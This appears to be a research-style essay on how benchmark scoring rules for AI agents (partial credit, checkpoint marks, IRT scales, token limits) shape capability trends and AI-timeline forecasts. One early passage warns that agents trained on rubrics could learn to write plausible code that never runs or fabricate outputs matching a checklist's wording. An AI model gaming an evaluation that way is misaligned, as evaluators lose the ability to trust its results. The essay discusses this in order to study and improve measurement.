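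A separate measure can track lost progress without changing the score. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) divides the final score by the highest score reached, so a run that peaks at 0.8 and ends at 0.6 keeps 75% of its peak. It also gives credit for recovering from a drop, but gives less if the recovery is slower. Neither measure should be used alone, because a run that never achieves anything has no progress to lose and so keeps 100% of its peak.

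A benchmark that developers may train on should score the final state and give a substantial bonus for completion. Its weights also need more care, because they influence what developers train models to do. Under PaperBench's rubrics, a developer could raise a model's score substantially by training it to write plausible code that never runs. Hiding the rubric from the agent during a run doesn't stop a developer from training on the score. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit* warns that an agent trained on a checklist could learn to fabricate outputs that match the checklist's wording.

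Training can also weaken the link between partial scores and ability. If developers reward early checkpoints, agents may reach them more often without getting better at finishing tasks. An evaluator can test for this by keeping some tasks private and comparing older and newer agents with the same partial score on the public tasks. If the newer agents finish fewer of the private tasks, the public score has become inflated.

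### Publishing the marks for each run

No single rule suits every purpose, so benchmark developers should publish the checkpoint marks for each run. Readers could then apply their own weights, add prerequisites, remove a faulty checkpoint or fit a generalized partial credit model (GPCM). The average scores of agents C and D, for example, are not enough to work out which agent would lead under other weights.

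Researchers already reuse published results in this way. Nguyen and Fithian recalculated METR's time horizons from its pass-or-fail results, and *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit* used 20,818 public runs that had only a final verdict. But the paper's judge had to infer partial scores from logs that often lacked the necessary evidence. Publishing the original marks would have avoided some of that guesswork.

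The marks take up little space. The seven agents in *The Hard Part Comes After Search* produced about 19,000 in total. Rerunning an agent is much more expensive than storing its marks. The best agent on OSWorld 2.0 cost about $72 per task, or roughly $7,800 for all 108 tasks. The benchmark's developers have released the agents' full runs, which also let others look for harmful steps that the checkpoints missed.

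Publishing full logs can reveal solutions to future models, and logs of security exercises can contain working attacks. Developers can reduce these risks by publishing the marks with a short label for each checkpoint and keeping the logs and exact tests private. The labels should be clear enough for readers to judge what each checkpoint is worth.

Published marks also make it easier to choose a rule after seeing the results. A company could try hundreds of weightings and advertise the one that puts its own agent first, so the benchmark's developers should still fix a main scoring rule before anyone runs an agent. Others can then use the marks to test how much a ranking depends on that rule. If one agent reaches every checkpoint at least as often as another, it cannot rank lower under any fixed, non-negative weights.

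## What the scoring rule does to trends and forecasts

A trend line joins the results of several generations of agents, and a scoring rule can affect the scores of weak and strong generations differently. Even if agents improve at a steady rate, their scores may rise at an increasing, decreasing or constant rate, depending on the rule.

### One improvement, several curves

Suppose a task has ten equally hard checkpoints that an agent must pass in order, and a failure ends the run. The best agent's odds of passing each checkpoint start at 1 to 1 and double every period until they reach 16 to 1. If its chance of passing each checkpoint is *p*, its chance of finishing the task is p¹⁰, and its average fraction score is (p + p² + … + p¹⁰) ÷ 10.

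| Period | Odds at each checkpoint | Chance at each checkpoint | Runs finished | Average fraction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 2 | 2 | 67% | 1.7% | 20% |
| 3 | 4 | 80% | 11% | 36% |
| 4 | 8 | 89% | 31% | 55% |
| 5 | 16 | 94% | 55% | 73% |

Under binary scoring, the ability seems to appear suddenly. An evaluator who gave the first agent 100 runs would have a 91% chance of seeing no successes, yet the agent four periods later finishes more than half of its runs. The fraction score, by contrast, rises by 10 to 20 points every period.

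The fraction score reaches 50% about one period before the completion rate does. The lead is longer at lower levels, and the fraction score reaches 10% almost two periods earlier. If the task had 20 checkpoints, both scores would reach 50% about a period later, and the gap between them would be nearly the same.

Ability estimated with the sequential model of item response theory (IRT) would rise in a straight line. If every checkpoint has a difficulty of 0, the agent's ability is the natural logarithm of its odds of passing one, so it rises from 0 to 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 2.77. This result assumes that the task has a single path, that the checkpoints are independent once ability is known, that they share the same slope, and that their difficulties stay the same from one period to the next.

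If an analyst has only the completion results and fits a Rasch model to them, the estimated gains in ability are 2.9, 1.9, 1.3 and 1.0. Progress appears to be slowing, although the completion rate itself seemed to accelerate. The log odds of the fraction score rise by 0.79, 0.82, 0.80 and 0.77, which is much closer to the truth.

### Can the metric explain sudden abilities?

Researchers had a similar argument about language models before agents became common. Some abilities, such as adding four-digit numbers, seemed absent in small models and then appeared abruptly in large ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) proposed that the jumps came from the metric. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, and an answer of *L* digits counts only when every digit is right, accuracy is roughly *p*^*L*, which stays near zero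 until *p* is high. The average number of wrong digits, roughly *L*(1 − *p*), falls gradually as *p* rises.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four models of the GPT-3 family. Accuracy on longer arithmetic answers jumped with model size, but performance improved smoothly when they scored the same outputs by the number of edits needed to correct them. With more test questions, even the small models turned out to be more accurate than chance. In a large public collection of tasks, two strict metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed sudden abilities. The researchers also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a metric that produced a jump.

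A pass mark can also make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which the result changes from 0 to 1 when a steadily rising score crosses the pass mark.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, disputes how Schaeffer and colleagues identified jumps. Their test divides the total improvement by the typical improvement from one model to the next. In the survey's example, four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The result is 85 ÷ 10, or 8.5, which is too low to count as a sudden ability even though the last model improves by 70 points. The survey also argues that some tasks, including modular arithmetic, still show jumps after a change of metric.

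Other researchers found jumps in measures that have no threshold. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used two sets of multiple-choice questions to test models saved partway through training. Accuracy, a squared-error score, and the probability a model gave to the correct answer all started to improve only after the model's general prediction error had fallen below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary.

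*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small networks that were trained on addition and differed only in their random starting point. Their results fell into separate clusters, even on a continuous measure, the largest error on any single token. This suggests that a smooth curve can also mislead. If larger networks are more likely to fall in the cluster that performs well, the average over many networks will rise gradually even though each network either has the ability or lacks it.

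A strict metric is therefore enough to produce a jump, but some jumps have other causes. If agents' fraction scores rise steadily while their completion rate jumps, that is decent evidence that the metric is responsible. The jump still matters to people who need agents to finish tasks, or who fear that they will, because the completion rate really does rise. In the ten-checkpoint example, it goes from 11% to 55% in two periods.

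### A smoother curve and a better forecast

Suppose a forecaster has the results of the first three periods and wants to predict the completion rate in the fifth, which will be 55%. Fitting a straight line to different quantities gives very different answers:

| Quantity extrapolated | Forecast completion rate |
|---|---|
| Completion rate | 20% |
| Log odds of completion | 95% |
| Odds of passing a checkpoint | 26% |
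| Log odds of passing a checkpoint | 55% |

The last forecast is exactly right only because the example assumes that those log odds rise in a straight line. With real agents, the forecaster would not know which quantity to extrapolate.

Now suppose that the tenth checkpoint is impossible for all five agents. Their fraction scores become 10%, 19%, 35%, 52% and 67%. In the first three periods, these scores are within about a percentage point of the original ones, so a forecaster who saw only the averages could not tell a task that agents would soon complete from one they would never complete. The step counts on AISI's simulated networks had a similar weakness. They showed progress but did not indicate when an agent would first complete a run.

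Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran the most relevant test of forecasting methods in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They divided 38 language models with scores on six question-and-answer benchmarks into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from the release date or the amount of training computation. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, either a rating based on users' preferences (Elo) or an index summarising results across benchmarks.

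These are the typical errors for the leading models, as root mean squares, where 0.10 is ten percentage points:

| Method | From release date | From training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Through user ratings | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Through the benchmark index | 0.082 | 0.105 |

Using the index as an intermediate step cut the error of forecasts based on release date by about a third. This supports the premise of an IRT ability scale, that one general measure can help predict many results. But the test included few leading models, and some of the forecasts were for only two months ahead. It also didn't cover agents or checkpoint scores.

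Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and user ratings to forecast agents' results. They expected agents using the best available software to score 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. This forecast did well, as the best listed score had reached 95.5% by June 2026. They expected agents using their own simple software to reach 90% only in January 2028. The choice of software therefore moved the forecast by 22 months, which is probably much longer than the one-period gap in the example.

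One forecast for RE-Bench used graded scores from eight models. It had agents reaching the average expert's score around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Using graded scores doesn't make up for having data from so few models.

Højmark and colleagues found that multiplying an agent's chances of passing successive checkpoints often underestimates its completion rate, but it can greatly reduce random error. In the first period of the example, 100 attempts at each checkpoint would give an estimate of the 0.1% completion rate with a typical error of about a third of that rate, whereas 100 full runs would probably produce no successes.

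Højmark and colleagues also tested a method that measures how much help an agent needs. At each step, an expert looks through the agent's suggested actions in order of probability and picks the first useful one. Choosing the suggestion at position *i* multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1 ÷ (i(i + 1)), so choosing even the first suggestion halves the estimate. An agent whose first suggestion was right ten times in a row would get an estimate of 0.1%, although it might have finished without help. The estimates had little relation to the actual success rates.

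When one circumstance affects the whole run, multiplying checkpoint pass rates can also give the wrong completion rate. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which a hidden factor is favourable 10% of the time, and an agent passes both of a task's checkpoints when it is favourable and neither otherwise. Testing the checkpoints separately gives a 10% pass rate for each, and their product implies a 1% completion rate, but the agent finishes 10% of its runs.

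None of these studies tests whether partial scores from older agents predict how often later agents will finish. Such a test would use the checkpoint marks of agents released before a certain date to forecast how often agents released afterwards complete the same tasks. The partial scores would be worth using if these forecasts had smaller errors than forecasts based on the older agents' completion rates alone.

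### From a longer horizon to an earlier date

When a time horizon grows exponentially, a change in its level converts easily into a change in dates:

shift in date = doubling time × log₂(new horizon ÷ old horizon)

If a scoring rule doubles the measured horizon, every forecast date moves earlier by one doubling time. That is about seven months on the trend in METR's 2025 paper, and 3.6 months on the trend Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026. The same disagreement about scoring therefore moves forecast dates about half as much as it did in 2025.

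A change in the doubling time has a larger effect the further ahead the target is. Starting from a horizon of 12 hours, the waiting times are:

| Target horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1.0 | 7 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| 167 hours (a month of work) | 3.8 | 27 months | 14 months | 13 months |
| 2,000 hours (a year of work) | 7.4 | 52 months | 27 months | 25 months |

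Cotra gives an example from January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Extending that horizon to the end of the year gives 16 hours with METR's long-run doubling time of 212 days, 43 hours with the 118 days METR had estimated for models since 2024, and 54 hours with the roughly 3.5 months seen during 2025 alone. Doubling the starting horizon would double each forecast, but the choice of trend changes them by more than a factor of three. Cotra's median forecast of 24 hours looked much too low within weeks, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Cotra then guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

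Forecasters can also expect a trend to speed up or slow down. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer rapidly expand one form of training. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November shows no slowdown yet.

The trend also depends on the success rate used to define the horizon. A reader of the same post pointed out that Opus 4.6 appeared to leap ahead on the 50% horizon but lay roughly on the existing straight line for the 80% horizon.

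Scoring rules can change the level and slope of a trend, as they did in METR's test of continuous scores. Stricter rules can have an even larger effect. If reviewers rejected half of all passing work at every task length, an agent's success rate would never exceed 50%, so there would be no 50% horizon to extrapolate.

### How much an agent may spend

The limit on how many tokens an agent can use also affects the level and slope of a trend. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, measured how results on short security tasks changed as this limit rose. The best models' 80% horizon increased from roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million.

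AISI found that the minimum number of tokens an agent needed for a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, or slightly more slowly, on both its own security tasks and METR's software tasks. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and they count as failures whether or not the agent could have finished them.

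Newer models benefit more from a higher token limit, so the limit also changes the trend. For models released over the previous year, growth was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The Decoder reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days with the higher limit and 67 to 91 days with the lower one.

Moving to a later set of models shortened AISI's estimated doubling time by at least as much as raising the token limit did. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months. Its February estimate, which used the lower token limit and covered models since late 2024, was 4.7 months, or about 143 days.

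The effects on the level can be compared by converting them all into months:

| Change | Effect on the horizon | At 7 months per doubling | At 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous scores (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | About 2 times as long | 7 months earlier | 4 months earlier |
| Private tasks only (Opus 4.6) | 40% shorter | 5 months later | 3 months later |
| 80% success instead of 50% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | About a quarter as long | 14 months later | 7 months later |
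| 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million (best models on AISI's tasks) | 7 times as long | 20 months earlier | 10 months earlier |

The token limit has the largest effect here, although this estimate comes from a different set of tasks and a twentyfold change in the limit. On AISI's low-limit trend, a sevenfold increase corresponds to only six to eight months. The scoring rule and the choice of tasks have smaller effects, similar in size.

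Partial credit makes scores less sensitive to the token limit. In the ten-checkpoint example, suppose no run in the fifth period has enough tokens to get past the eighth checkpoint. The completion rate falls from 55% to zero, but the fraction score falls only from 73% to 61%. The fraction score still doesn't measure what the agent would have done with more tokens, so it is not a substitute for raising the limit.

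*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting a curve of results against computation instead of a single score. It also warns that a flat curve may result from the test setup, for example if the agent has no chance to use the extra tokens well. AISI found that extra tokens helped most when agents could check their own work. On a health benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual limit.

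### How published forecasts use these measures

The AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, uses time horizons to forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published three months after its previous forecast, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028.

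Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe two large weaknesses of this method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about how much the trend will steepen. In August, the group therefore added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The new method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals.

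Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1. Growing from 1 to 19 would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

This method avoids pass marks, but its starting level is very uncertain. In a survey, Anthropic employees estimated their uplift at about 4. The low end of a METR study was 1.04, though METR thought this was biased downward. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers, starting at 4 gives a date in September 2027, and starting at 1.04 gives one in spring 2030. The gap between these dates is larger than any in the table of horizon changes, because subtracting 1 turns 1.04 and 4 into 0.04 and 3.

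In November, the group shortened its forecasts sharply, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving on an index that, like Epoch AI's, combines many tests. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the index had risen about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since. METR's main estimate of the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under different assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

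METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI now makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it was historically (roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9). This estimate depends heavily on the difficulty assumptions. With the same 80% share, METR's alternative assumptions would give anything from 1.1 to 2.5, and the low end would imply almost no speed-up from AI. METR had other evidence, but Anthropic removed from the public report most of what METR found most informative.

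All the forecasters now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which could replace a company's whole human research staff, to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They compare several extrapolations:

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, restricted to paths that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in the quality of AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
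| Growth in AI's uplift to research software work per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research work that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Researchers' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

These dates are only partly independent, because several rely on the same speed-up or the same company's reports. The third method also treats each point on the index as the same amount of ability, which may be wrong.

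### Whether a unit of ability is always the same size

In August 2026, Gregory Lewis argued that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units. Someone who scores six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who scores four, but not 50% better. If hours of time horizon were equal units, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, from about five hours to 12, would be a greater advance than everything before it. On an index like Epoch AI's, the size of a point depends on the assumed shape of the curve, and a different shape might fit the scores just as well.

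Lewis also suspects that part of the acceleration seen since 2024 comes from the tests. METR's shortest tasks are single actions, while its longer ones chain many actions, so small differences in skill have a larger effect on the longer tasks. In the ten-checkpoint example, the log odds of passing one checkpoint rise by 0.69 every period, but the log odds of finishing all ten rise by between 1.0 and 2.9. If agents progress steadily from single-action tasks to chained ones, a scale that treats both alike will show a speed-up.

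An IRT scale addresses part of the objection. In the Rasch model, each additional unit of ability adds the same amount to the log odds of success on every task. An analyst can check whether the tasks share this slope and, if they don't, analyze single actions separately from long chains. A partial-credit model can also use the checkpoint results directly, which removes the distortion caused by requiring success on all ten checkpoints.

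But these are equal units of log odds on a particular set of tasks, and the data don't show that they are equal units of capability. In the example, the agent's ability could be written as log odds (0, 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 2.77) or as odds (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16). With the matching formula, both scales predict the same results for every run, yet progress is steady on the first and exponential on the second. More runs by the same agents could not show which description is right.

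Statements such as "progress is now 1.9 times as fast" therefore depend on the chosen scale. The scale doesn't affect rankings or the date on which agents first finish half of their runs on a given task. Forecasts of that date still depend on which quantity the forecaster extends in a straight line, which is why the two versions of the same checkpoint results gave forecasts of 26% and 55%. A forecaster can choose the quantity by testing which one would have predicted past agents' completion rates more accurately, without deciding what a unit of capability is.
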